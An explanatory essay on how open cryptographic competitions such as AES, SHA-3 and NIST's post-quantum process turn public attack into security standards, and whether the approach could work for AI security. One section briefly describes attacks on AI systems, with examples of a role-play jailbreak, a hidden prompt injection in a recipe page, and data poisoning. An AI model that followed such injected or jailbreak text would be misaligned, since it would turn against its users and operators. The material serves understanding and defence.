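# Developing AI security standards through open submissions and sustained public attack

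## Security standards and the case for open attack

A security standard is a published document that specifies how to protect something against attackers. Governments, industry committees and international bodies write these standards, buyers cite them in contracts, and laboratories check products against them. Many of the best-known examples come from cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues the cryptographic standards that federal agencies must follow. Banks, software companies and foreign governments use them too, so a flaw in one affects many systems outside the federal government.

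Many cryptographic standards are chosen through open competitions. An agency publishes a call for designs, anyone may submit one, and the agency publishes all the submissions. Anyone may then try to break them over several years before the agency picks a winner. AI systems now face deliberate attacks too, which raises the question of whether an open competition could produce tested security standards for them.

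### What a standard can specify

Some standards specify a design. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) sets out a cipher step by step, so that companies can independently build products that read each other's messages. A test-method standard fixes how to measure and report a property but leaves the product's construction open. A fire test for doors, for example, sets the furnace temperature and duration, and the manufacturer chooses the wood. The closest equivalent in NIST's cryptographic work is its validation programme, which has checked encryption products against published requirements since 1995. Other documents describe management practice, such as NIST's guidance on how an organisation should look after its keys. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014), which presents seven outside experts' findings on how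 the agency makes its standards, mentions all three NIST examples.

The distinction matters because attackers can test only some of these documents. A cipher is fixed, so one successful attack shows that it is insecure. An attacker can show that a test method is inadequate by building a product that passes the test but fails in use. Attackers can't show that a key-management policy is flawed in either of these ways, though an auditor can check whether staff follow it.

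### Why testing cannot show security

Ordinary testing samples the conditions that a product will meet. This works for bridges and printers because nobody chooses those conditions to make the product fail. Suppose a login program fails on exactly one input out of 2^64, roughly 18 billion billion. A tester trying a million inputs a second would need more than half a million years to try them all, and the flaw would almost never matter in everyday use. But an opponent who finds the flaw by reading the code can trigger it on the first attempt. To find it beforehand, the tester has to anticipate what the opponent would choose, and the opponent may be cleverer, be better paid or have the benefit of later knowledge.

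Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven and one of the experts who reported to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, described several difficulties in judging security. Users face different threats, so they struggle to agree on what "secure" means. Designs are hard to rank on one scale because attacks require different amounts of computing time, memory and collected messages. Mathematical proofs help, but they hold only within their models and can be wrong. The original proof for GCM, a way of using ciphers that NIST standardised, contained errors that cryptographers found and repaired only in 2012. For basic building blocks such as ciphers, Preneel saw no substitute for intensive attack by a large group of researchers. Their work provides evidence of security when they find no realistic attack on the full design and can break only much weaker versions. Cryptographers call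 the gap between the full design and the strongest version broken the security margin. It tends to shrink as computers get faster and attackers get better ideas.

If the main evidence for a design's security is that capable people have failed to break it, the strength of that evidence depends on who tried and for how long. The designers are poor judges because they have already defended against every attack they could think of. An agency's own staff may be too few; Ronald Rivest of MIT, another of the experts, counted "just a handful" of cryptographers at NIST. These are reasons to let outsiders attack a design, and to do so before it is adopted, since a standard used in millions of devices is slow and expensive to remove.

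### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers concluded long ago that a system should be secure even if its design is public, despite the obvious worry that publishing it helps the enemy. As Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later advised assuming that the enemy knows the system. In modern practice the secret is the key, a random number that users can replace in seconds, while the design is harder to replace.

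Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design helps a little, because an attacker must first learn how the design works, but they object to relying on secrecy. A flaw exists even if nobody has published it, so hiding it leaves users exposed to whoever finds it first. Secrecy also keeps other designers from learning what to avoid.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designers, though, and doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine their designs. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws this reveals. Preneel suspected that some NIST documents had received less scrutiny than they needed, because the agency had published so much in fifteen years that researchers couldn't keep up. He did not apply this criticism to the open competitions.

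### DES: a public call and a private review

NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, came fairly close to an open competition in the 1970s. In May 1973 it asked the public for a cipher to protect unclassified government data, received nothing suitable, and asked again in August 1974. IBM then submitted a cipher based on its earlier one, Lucifer. The Bureau published the proposal in 1975, took comments, held two workshops, and issued the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977. But it had also consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts those of others. The final cipher had a shorter key and altered internals, and nobody told the public why.

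An attacker can always try every key, and each bit removed from the key halves the work. Lucifer had a 128-bit key and the first proposal for DES a 64-bit one; the final standard had 56 bits, or about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The cut from 64 bits to 56 reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of 256. Edward Felten of Princeton, who also reported to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, knew of no technical justification for the cut and observed that a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. Steve Lipner of Microsoft, comparing DES with Lucifer, acknowledged that the shorter key suited the hardware of the day. NIST judged that 80 bits had ceased to be adequate by 2013. Preneel worked backwards from that date, assuming that computing power grew at its usual pace, and calculated that 56 bits were adequate until 1977, the year the standard came out. In 1998 the Electronic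 Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. NIST withdrew the standard in 2005.

The altered internals were the S-boxes, lookup tables that do most of the scrambling. Critics wrongly suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small differences between inputs pass through a cipher. The DES tables resisted it much better than random tables would have. IBM's researchers had discovered the technique in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Lipner reported that Lucifer with its original tables had significantly less than 56 bits of strength against an opponent who knew the technique, despite its 128-bit key.

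So the private review repaired the cipher's tables, while the NSA's influence weakened its key. Outsiders could see that the key was short, and the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected to it before the Bureau adopted the standard. But outsiders had no good way to judge the tables. Route Fifty reported in *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (2001) that the industry had mistrusted the government's handling of DES but joined in enthusiastically when NIST chose its successor, AES, by open competition.

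### Dual_EC_DRBG: warnings without consequences

NIST didn't hold a competition for every standard. Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess, and software makes them with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a secret starting number into a long stream of bits. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that specified four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA through X9, a financial industry standards committee whose drafts were hard for the public to obtain.

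The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which it is easy to multiply a point by a whole number and practically impossible to undo the multiplication. At each step it holds a secret number s. It multiplies Q by s to make its output and P by s to make its next secret number. With randomly chosen points this appears safe. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person takes the output point sQ, multiplies it by d, and gets

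d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which yields the next secret number, and with it every later output. The generator does trim some bits from each output, and the eavesdropper has to guess them, but it trims too few to make guessing hard. A secret like d is a trapdoor. The NSA supplied P and Q.

Members of X9 knew by 2005 that a trapdoor was possible; a patent application from that January described the trapdoor and a way to choose points that would exclude it. In 2006 researchers showed that the generator's output was also biased. Trimming more bits from the output would have removed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical, but the NSA said the change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the trapdoor at a major cryptography conference in 2007. NIST responded to press criticism by saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and it kept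 the generator. Users could generate their own points, but NIST recommended the NSA's and required products to include them to pass validation. More than 50 products containing the generator passed, which shows the limits of checking products against a faulty standard.

In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed an NSA programme to influence encryption standards and insert vulnerabilities into commercial systems. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST (2014) listed the algorithm's removal from the draft standard among the agency's reforms.

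The outside experts convened by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology disagreed about blame. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had built in a trapdoor, and Rivest thought it almost certain, but Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately tried to undermine the algorithm. Felten believed that NIST had acted in good faith. Preneel called NIST negligent and said he lacked the documents to rule out complicity. According to him, NIST staff asked in October 2004 who had generated the points and were told that the NSA had given instructions not to discuss it. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. In what may be the best diagnosis, NIST's own staff told the experts that they had asked themselves whether they believed there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise something that could have one.

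The committee strongly encouraged open competitions "where appropriate". Preneel thought they were expensive and not feasible for every standard, but still the best guarantee of broad evaluation. NIST finalised its revised procedures in March 2016.

Openness alone did not protect users in either case. Outsiders pointed out the short DES key and both faults in Dual_EC_DRBG years before the agency acted, but their findings had no fixed consequence. NIST's standard offered its generators as options, and none had to beat another to be included. Open attack protects users when a successful attack, or a constant that nobody will explain, rules out adopting a design.

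### How people attack AI systems

The AI systems that concern security researchers learn their behaviour from data. They include image classifiers, language models, and agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, produced a taxonomy for NIST of attacks on such systems. It covers every stage from training to deployment, as HSToday noted in *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft that focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

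An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a model err where a person would not. A classifier might label a photograph of a cat as a toaster after someone alters the pixels in ways no viewer would notice.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. For example, an AI maths tutor that is only allowed to give hints might give the full answer when a pupil writes the request as a scene in a play.

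In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material the system reads, turning the system against its user or operator. For example, a recipe page could contain a hidden line that makes an assistant praise one brand of flour in its summary.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds misleading examples to a model's training data. With enough mislabelled photographs, a classifier might learn to label any dog in a red collar as a cat.

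The argument against ordinary testing applies to all four, because a developer who tests a model on typical requests learns little about the request an attacker will choose. It is less clear that the cryptographers' remedy applies. An agency could invite anyone to submit AI defences and let everyone attack them for years, but the survivors might not deserve to become standards. A cipher's designer can make a precise claim, for example that no attack recovers the key with less computation than trying every key, and anyone can check whether an attack refutes it. Somebody would first have to write such a claim for a model that should refuse some requests and answer others.

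## How a cryptographic competition turns submissions into a standard

The agency that runs a cryptographic competition sets most of the definition of security in its call for submissions, so the designers don't have to invent their own. The AES competition, which NIST ran from 1997 to 2001 to replace DES, set the pattern for most later ones, and NIST published enough about it for outsiders to follow nearly every step.

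### The call and the fifteen candidates

NIST announced on 2 January 1997 that it wanted a new encryption standard and asked the public how to choose one. It took written comments on draft criteria, held a public workshop in April, and issued the formal call for submissions on 12 September. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) explains that the call asked for a block cipher, which encrypts data in chunks of fixed size under a secret key. The cipher had to use 128-bit chunks and accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits.

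Most of the security claim follows from those numbers. Finding a 128-bit key by trying keys one at a time takes 2^127 attempts on average. If someone can find the key with much less work, the cipher is weaker than a 128-bit cipher should be.

In the call, NIST also told designers how it would judge their submissions. Security came first, followed by "cost", which covered licence fees, speed and memory. NIST also wanted a cipher that was simple, flexible and easy to build in both hardware and software.

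Submitters had to supply a specification, their own security analysis, and working code in C and Java. They also had to list every patent they knew of that a user of the cipher might infringe, and provide written agreements that everyone could use those patents free of charge if the cipher won. NIST later warned that it might bring antitrust proceedings against anyone who hid a patent and then tried to enforce it.

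This stage eliminated six incomplete submissions, which were listed at the first conference in August 1998, according to IEEE's *First Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Candidate Conference*. NIST accepted fifteen others, from twelve countries. Entrants included IBM, Deutsche Telekom, the Japanese telephone company NTT, a small Costa Rican company and several groups of academics.

### Which candidates fell

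The first break came during that same conference, when the cryptographer Eli Biham and several other attendees worked out an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's cipher. A cipher's key schedule turns the user's key into a series of subkeys for the different stages of encryption. MAGENTA's key schedule was symmetric, which allowed attackers to find a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps if they could first get 2^64 blocks of their own choosing encrypted under that key.

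Nobody could have carried this out. The chosen blocks alone would fill about 295 million terabytes. But the attack showed that MAGENTA was far weaker than its key length implied, and in a competition that counts as a break even if no user is in danger. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round*, listed five candidates with major attacks against them:

| Candidate | What the attackers claimed |
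|---|---|
| MAGENTA | 2^64 chosen blocks and about as many steps are enough to find a 128-bit key |
| LOKI97 | An attack needs only about 2^56 encrypted blocks |
| FROG | About one key in 2^30 is weak, and an attacker can find a weak key with about 2^56 work |
| HPC | One 128-bit key in 256 has 2^30 equivalents that encrypt identically |
| DEAL | A 192-bit key gives no more security than a 128-bit key |

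NIST itself confirmed the results on MAGENTA, LOKI97 and HPC. All five ciphers were also among the slowest, which made them easy to drop. There were lesser attacks on CRYPTON, DFC, E2 and SAFER+, mostly on shortened versions or on the longest keys, and NIST rejected these four on their overall profiles. It also rejected CAST-256, which appears in neither of its lists of attacks.

DFC's French designers offered a mathematical proof that it resisted certain attacks. Other cryptographers used attacks that the proof didn't cover, and these worked on shortened versions of DFC. The designers maintained that the proof added some assurance, but conceded that provable security was "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

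Several designers whose ciphers had been attacked offered repairs. The rules allowed minor changes, called tweaks, until 15 May 1999, and NIST accepted one that would help MARS, IBM's cipher, run on cheap smart cards. Deutsche Telekom's representative said that MAGENTA's weakness was easy to remove and that he was choosing among several new key schedules. When asked about repairing FROG, David Wagner, who had helped attack it, thought there was probably a quick fix for the weak keys he had found, but he wouldn't have been confident that FROG had no others. Because a repaired cipher is partly new, the months people spent attacking the original provide less evidence that the repaired version is secure.

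In August 1999 NIST named five finalists: MARS; RC6, from RSA Laboratories; Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen; Serpent, by Ross Anderson, Biham and Lars Knudsen; and Twofish, by Bruce Schneier and five colleagues.

### Why rival designers attack each other

Many of these attackers were competitors, so NIST did not have to hire them. The second conference, in Rome in March 1999, had a session of five talks on attacks. *Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference* (Dworkin, 1999) shows that four of the speakers were designers of rival candidates. Members of the Twofish team attacked SAFER+ and FROG, Rijmen and Knudsen attacked LOKI97, and Biham presented the attack on MAGENTA.

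Designers who break a rival's cipher remove a competitor and get a publication. They also know where to look for weaknesses, because they have just spent months thinking about how to defend a cipher of the same kind. Outsiders with no candidate also took part. Sean Murphy of the University of London, for example, showed that Twofish's subkeys were slightly less uniform than its designers had claimed.

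Self-interest makes people work hard on attacks, but it also biases their other judgments. The chairman of the first session in Rome advised the audience to consider who had produced each set of figures and what they wanted. Biham proposed adjusting the ciphers' speeds for how cautiously each was designed, which put his own cipher, Serpent, second. When asked why he had used timings that seemed to favour Serpent, he said they came from his own computer and invited others to try different timings. A designer of RC6 did so and got a different ranking.

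This bias matters less for attacks, because anyone can check the mathematics. Wagner admitted an error in his team's paper on FROG, and the Twofish team later explained why an attack it had reported on its own cipher didn't work. A speed ranking is harder to settle because it depends on the computer, programmer and method chosen.

### Reduced-round attacks and the security margin

By the end of the second round, nobody had reported an attack on any of the five finalists, so NIST could not have ranked them by breaks alone. Cryptographers get more information by attacking weakened versions of the designs.

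Each finalist encrypts a block by applying a scrambling step many times. One application is a round. Few rounds leave patterns that an attacker can exploit, and more rounds bury them. Attackers therefore start with a version that has only a few rounds, break it, and see how far they can extend the attack. Rijndael has 10 rounds with a 128-bit key. The best attacks that Nechvatal and colleagues collected in 2001 show how steeply the cost rises:

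| Rounds of Rijndael | Chosen blocks needed | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 512 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 2^40 |
| 6 | About 26 billion | 2^44 |
| 7 | All but one in 512 of the 2^128 possible blocks | 2^120 |
| 8 to 10 (128-bit key) | No attack reported | No attack reported |

Anyone with a computer can break four rounds immediately. The designers had published an attack on six rounds that took 2^72 operations, and before the competition ended others cut this to 2^44, or about 18 trillion, which is within reach of ordinary hardware. The seven-round attack is useless in practice because it requires the encryption of nearly every possible block, and an attacker who has that can already read almost any message by looking it up. It still matters to cryptographers because it takes 128 times fewer operations than trying every key. By the end of the competition, the number of rounds that anyone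 could break had risen only from six to seven.

Results like these let cryptographers put a number on the security margin. Suppose that a cipher has 12 rounds and that cryptographers estimate it needs 10 to be secure. Its margin is 2 extra rounds on top of 10, or 20 per cent. Since nobody knows how many rounds a cipher really needs, a more concrete measure divides the full number by the largest number that anyone has attacked. These are the figures for the finalists:

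| Finalist | Full rounds | Most rounds attacked | Ratio | NIST's verdict on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | 3.6 | High |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | 2.7 | High |
| MARS (core rounds) | 16 | 5 or 11 | 3.2 or 1.5 | High |
| Rijndael (128-bit key) | 10 | 7 | 1.4 | Adequate |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | 1.3 | Adequate |

A jury can use such figures to compare ciphers that nobody has broken. Attacks usually improve over the years, so a cipher that fails at 9 rounds out of 32 is a safer choice than one that fails at 15 out of 20. Partial attacks also test how well designers understand their cipher. RC6's designers had estimated that as many as 16 of its 20 rounds might be vulnerable, and a later attack on 15 rounds was consistent with that estimate. An attack on 18 would have suggested that they had misjudged the cipher, even if the full version remained unbroken.

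NIST was right to be wary of these ratios, though. MARS has two figures because attackers could break 11 core rounds with the cipher's outer layers removed, but only 5 with them in place. Twofish also needs two rounds to change as much of the data as Rijndael changes in one.

The more serious problem is that the ratio depends on how hard people have tried to break the cipher. A simple cipher with a well-known ancestor attracts more attackers and so may look weaker than an obscure one. NIST knew of no outsider who had broken a version of Twofish simplified only by removing rounds; the six-round attacks all came from Twofish's own designers. Its high ratio may therefore partly reflect a lack of attention. NIST admitted that judging the security of any unbroken cipher was "largely guesswork" and declined to reduce the evidence to one number.

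### Why NIST chose Rijndael

The second round ended on 15 May 2000, a month after a third conference, in New York. NIST had received 136 sets of comments, up from 56 in the first round. A team of its own security staff then chose the winner.

The team first considered giving each cipher a numerical score, but decided against it because people disagreed about how to weigh the criteria, and a formula that the public hadn't debated would look unfair. It also decided to pick one winner with no official backup. Supporters of several winners wanted a spare in case someone broke the first. Manufacturers objected that customers would expect products to include every approved cipher, and at the New York conference the vast majority favoured a single winner.

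Some commenters asked NIST to add rounds to certain candidates. One suggested using twice as many rounds as the best attack could break, which would have taken Rijndael from 10 rounds to 14 for its shortest key. NIST refused because the designers hadn't asked for more rounds, nobody agreed on how many to add, and for some ciphers it wasn't clear how the extra rounds should work. People would also have had to repeat or estimate the speed measurements.

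NIST concluded that all five finalists were secure enough, so it chose among them on the other criteria. Rijndael ran well on almost every kind of processor, from large ones to smart cards. In one smart-card study, it needed 66 bytes of working memory and about 35,000 processor cycles to prepare a key and encrypt a block, while Serpent needed 164 bytes and about 219,000 cycles. Serpent did very well in dedicated hardware but was generally the slowest finalist in software. Nechvatal and colleagues acknowledged that any of the five could have served as the standard and that none was "outstandingly superior to the rest". NIST announced in October 2000 that it had chosen Rijndael, published a draft standard for comment the following February, and approved it in November 2001.

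NIST also chose Rijndael because it judged the cipher to be among the easiest to protect against attackers who measure a device's power use or timing. This was too optimistic about timing. Fast Rijndael software usually looks values up in tables, and on many processors the lookup time depends on which entries the processor has recently used. Attackers later learned to recover keys from these variations. Extra rounds add a security margin only against the kinds of attack that people have been looking for, and they don't stop this one because the leak comes from the software that runs the cipher, not from its mathematics.

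### What later competitions changed

NIST used the same method to choose SHA-3, a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and finding two files with the same fingerprint should be infeasible. NIST received 64 submissions in 2008, four times as many as for AES, and chose Keccak in 2012. Speed measurement had also improved since the AES competition. Researchers ran a public collection of test programs, which by late 2009 covered 180 implementations of 66 hash functions. Anyone could change the number of rounds and run the tests again, which removed one of the objections NIST had raised to altering AES candidates.

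NIST also gave weight to variety. Keccak had received somewhat less analysis than three of the other finalists, but it worked on quite different principles from SHA-2, the existing standard, so a single new attack was less likely to break both.

CAESAR, a competition announced in 2013, was organised by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, with no government agency in charge. It was for authenticated ciphers, which both hide a message and reveal whether anyone has altered it. A committee of 17 specialists chose six ciphers for three kinds of use, such as small devices or fast servers. The committee had to base its decisions on published analyses, and designers who lobbied it in private risked disqualification. In each submission, the designers had to explain their choices, discuss how someone could hide a weakness in such a cipher, and declare that they had not done so. A dishonest designer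 could still sign the declaration, but reviewers could question a weak explanation. The competition was planned for five years but took six because both designers and attackers asked for more time.

NIST's post-quantum competition is the largest so far. A powerful quantum computer would break the public-key methods that computers use to agree on keys and sign messages, so in 2016 NIST called for replacements. It accepted 69 candidates the following year, kept 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020, and let designers tweak their submissions between rounds. Designers, attackers and NIST staff argued on a public mailing list.

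Many public-key methods have no rounds to remove, so attackers can practise on smaller parameters, such as shorter keys, and work out how the required computation grows with size. NIST encouraged designers to specify deliberately weak versions for this purpose. It also defined the required strength by comparison with its existing standards. At the lowest level, an attack had to be at least as hard as searching for a 128-bit AES key.

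In 2022 NIST chose four methods and kept four more for further study, including SIKE, which researchers broke soon afterwards. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024 and selected another method, HQC, in March 2025. Most of the signature methods it chose in 2022 relied on related mathematics, so it opened an additional competition for signatures. It accepted 40 candidates in 2023 and advanced 14 of them to a second round in October 2024.

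### How a competition can raise the risk

Bernstein argues that competitions can add risks of their own, and that cryptographers have hardly studied how large these risks are. He doesn't regard competitions as a mistake, though, and he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without them.

A competition draws skilled people to the subject, but it also gives them dozens of new designs to attack, so each design may get too little scrutiny. Each round of cuts concentrates their effort on fewer candidates. Even so, people had only nine months to attack the five AES finalists before comments closed. A group of European experts complained at the time that the effort had been very limited compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had spent on DES.

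Another risk is that choosing the fastest unbroken cipher favours designers who leave only a small security margin. The AES competition set a minimum key length but no minimum security margin. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of differential cryptanalysis, proposed in Rome that NIST and the finalists' designers set the number of rounds together, and others there also asked NIST for guidance. NIST left the decision to each team.

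The Serpent team thought 16 rounds were sufficient but used 32, which made the cipher slower. Bernstein calculates that Serpent would need only 12 rounds to reach 128-bit security against the attacks now known, at about 75 elementary operations per bit of data. Rijndael would need 8 rounds and about 160 operations per bit. Operation counts don't translate directly into speed on a real processor, so this doesn't prove that NIST chose wrongly, but it does suggest that the result depended partly on how cautious each team was in choosing its number of rounds. Serpent's loss also influenced later designers. Bernstein, for example, used 20 rounds in his own cipher, Salsa20, which was far more than he could break, but he didn't dare use more.

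Bernstein also criticises the way NIST compared speeds. Biham measured Rijndael at 1,276 cycles per block on a Pentium processor, while the Twofish team reported 320 on the same type of chip. Most of the difference probably came from the programming. NIST left some of the fastest Serpent programs out of its comparison, partly because finding them had taken 1,000 hours of computer time. Bernstein thinks this is a trivial amount for software that millions of machines might run. Because NIST had published no weights for its criteria, nobody could work out whether including those programs would have changed the result.

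Letting experts choose doesn't remove this difficulty. Bernstein recruited specialists for CAESAR so that they could act on suspicions that no rule captures, but he promised that they wouldn't have to publish their own analyses. He admits he can't prove that their judgement was more reliable than a rule of picking the fastest unbroken cipher. He also identifies plausible ways for a competition to go wrong without measuring how much each one matters, and as a frequent competitor he isn't a neutral observer. The case for longer deadlines and compulsory security margins is still fairly strong, because both address the fact that attacks improve after the jury has chosen.

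### What the process relied on

Seven conditions made it possible for these competitions to turn submissions into standards:

1. The security claim was exact. Key lengths and required strengths told everyone how much work an attack had to save to count as a break.
2. The specification was public and compact. One expert could study a whole cipher, and NIST's staff thought RC6 simple enough to memorise.
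3. The target stayed fixed while people attacked it. Designers could make only small changes, and only between rounds.
4. Partial attacks came in degrees. An attacker who broke 7 rounds out of 10 had a result worth publishing, and the jury had evidence about a cipher that remained unbroken.
5. Capable people had reasons to attack and were free to publish. Rival designers wanted to win, and academics wanted papers.
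6. The attackers had enough time, or at least a good deal of it. AES allowed 21 months from the unveiling of the candidates to the final comments, and later competitions took longer.
7. A body that most participants trusted had the authority to choose. NIST could reject a broken cipher, end the argument over the survivors and issue a standard that federal agencies had to follow.

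## How often weak designs survive the process

NIST's post-quantum competition met most of these conditions, and nearly half of the designs it started with have since proved weak. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) checked which of the 69 designs that NIST accepted in 2017 had been publicly broken by November 2023. He wanted to know how well a round of public attack, and then NIST's own judgement, had separated strong designs from weak ones.

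### Counting the failures

NIST required every candidate to be at least as hard to break as AES-128 is by key search, which it estimated would take 2^143 elementary operations on an ordinary computer. Bernstein counts a design as broken if a published attack needs fewer operations than that against the smallest parameters its designers proposed. He judges the original 2017 designs, regardless of later repairs, and ignores mistakes in the software. When it is unclear how many operations an attack needs, he counts the design as unbroken.

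That last rule is generous. Bernstein lists Kyber, which NIST later standardised, as unbroken. Yet Kyber's designers estimated that attacking the latest version of their smallest parameters would take between 2^135 and 2^165 operations, a range that includes NIST's minimum.

| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted designs | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
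| Of those, chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those, rejected by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The attacks on 20 of the 33 broken designs were practical. Attackers could forge WalnutDSA signatures in under a second and break DAGS in 20 minutes. The first round of public attack exposed 21 weak designs, but a quarter of the survivors were broken later. NIST's selection did not lower that proportion, since it kept ten of the twelve survivors that were later broken and only half of the other 36.

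Bernstein checked whether bad luck could explain this. He calculated that if 28 of the 48 designs had been picked at random, there would be a chance below 1 in 100 that at least ten of the 28 would fail while no more than twelve of the 48 did, whatever the underlying failure rate.

This result is less striking than it sounds, because part of its rarity comes from requiring that so few of the 48 designs fail at all. Given twelve failures, random selection would include ten or more of them about 4 per cent of the time. The calculation also treats each failure as independent, and Bernstein concedes that they weren't. One paper broke four of the chosen designs together because all four used the same family of error-correcting codes. He also counts the parts of merged designs separately. Counting each merger once gives 7 failures among 24 chosen designs, against 2 among 20 rejected ones, and random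 selection would do at least that badly about one time in nine. The evidence that NIST chose worse than chance is therefore weak, though there is also no sign in these numbers that it chose better than chance.

Bernstein offers two main explanations. NIST may have put more weight on speed than it admitted, and fast designs may tend to be less secure. Alternatively, the chosen designs may have attracted more attackers, in which case the rejected ones look safe because few people kept trying to break them. Against the second explanation, he notes that several rejected designs closely resembled chosen ones, so an attack on one often applied to the other.

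Bernstein also quotes NIST's call for submissions, which named security as the most important factor, and its later statement that it wanted fewer candidates while keeping them diverse. Diversity might account for some of the failures, because an unusual design tends to rest on a problem that fewer people have studied. NIST maintains that it works transparently and has shown all its work, but Bernstein disputes this. NIST never published the weight it gave to each feature, and he found no stated reason for 17 of the rejections in the talk where NIST presented them.

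None of the breaks used a quantum computer, even though the competition was about quantum attacks. Bernstein suspects the rules were the reason. An attacker could break a candidate by using less computation than an AES key search, on either an ordinary or a quantum computer. For nearly every candidate, the best known attacks were closer to the ordinary target, so cryptographers had little reason to work on the harder quantum one. If he is right, the definition of a break influenced which weaknesses people looked for.

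### Rainbow and SIKE

Researchers broke two of the ten chosen designs in 2022, more than four years after NIST had published them. Ward Beullens found a way to compute the secret key of Rainbow, a signature scheme, from its public key in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. The other design, SIKE, was a method for agreeing on keys. NIST had advanced it to a fourth round only a few weeks before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Maino and Martindale independently found a fast attack, and later improvements recovered a secret from a larger version in 11 seconds.

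Both designs failed completely. An attack that should have been infeasible on any existing computer ran on one laptop. The competition was more successful than the designs, because outsiders found both attacks before NIST had standardised either design, and NIST had sent SIKE for further study instead of approving it.

The timing of the SIKE break was partly luck. If NIST had needed to decide on SIKE in the spring of 2022, it could have cited more than four years of unsuccessful attacks in SIKE's favour. Organisers can reject a weak design only if somebody thinks of the decisive attack before the deadline, and they can't control when that happens.

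### HAWK: two rounds of review and 60 hours of machine time

In 2026 an attack worked out largely by an AI model broke another late-stage candidate, HAWK, an entrant in NIST's additional competition for signatures. HAWK's secret key is a set of arrows between the points of a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, and its public key gives only the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. Anyone who finds another set of arrows on the same grid with the same lengths and angles can forge the owner's signatures.

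Cryptographers had been uneasy about this grid because it is so regular. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that disproved the assumption HAWK originally relied on, and the designers amended it. Then van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that knowing one suitable symmetry of the lattice would remove about half the bits of security against key recovery. Pulles, who belonged to the HAWK team, presented the warning at NIST's conference that September and remarked in a set of slides that HAWK had "dodged two bullets", meaning attacks that worked on its close mathematical relatives (Pulles, 2025, *Hawk*). At that point nobody knew how to compute such a symmetry from a public key.

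NIST was still looking for people to attack the candidates in December 2025, when Yi-Kai Liu sent the competition's mailing list a *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025). On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK and eight others (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). In the accompanying status report, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) asked for more analysis of HAWK's underlying problem, but thought that existing techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to the number system HAWK uses.

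The attack came out ten weeks later, on 28 July, in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic is an AI company, and the model that found the attack was its Claude Mythos Preview. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the mathematics. HAWK builds its numbers from a single complex number ζ, and the rules of arithmetic still hold if one replaces ζ with −ζ everywhere. Earlier attackers had worked with a different substitution, complex conjugation. The new attack has three steps:

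1. Use the substitution to compute, from the public key alone, a second lattice with half as many dimensions as the first. One of its shortest vectors encodes the missing symmetry.
2. Find those shortest vectors with an algorithm that the cryptographer Léo Ducas, another member of the HAWK team, had already published.
3. Turn the right vector into a working key by the method of van Gent and Pulles.

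The search for short vectors takes the most computation, and it gets exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. Going through the second lattice nearly halves that number.

| Version | Search dimension, before and after | Estimated cost, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2^64 → 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

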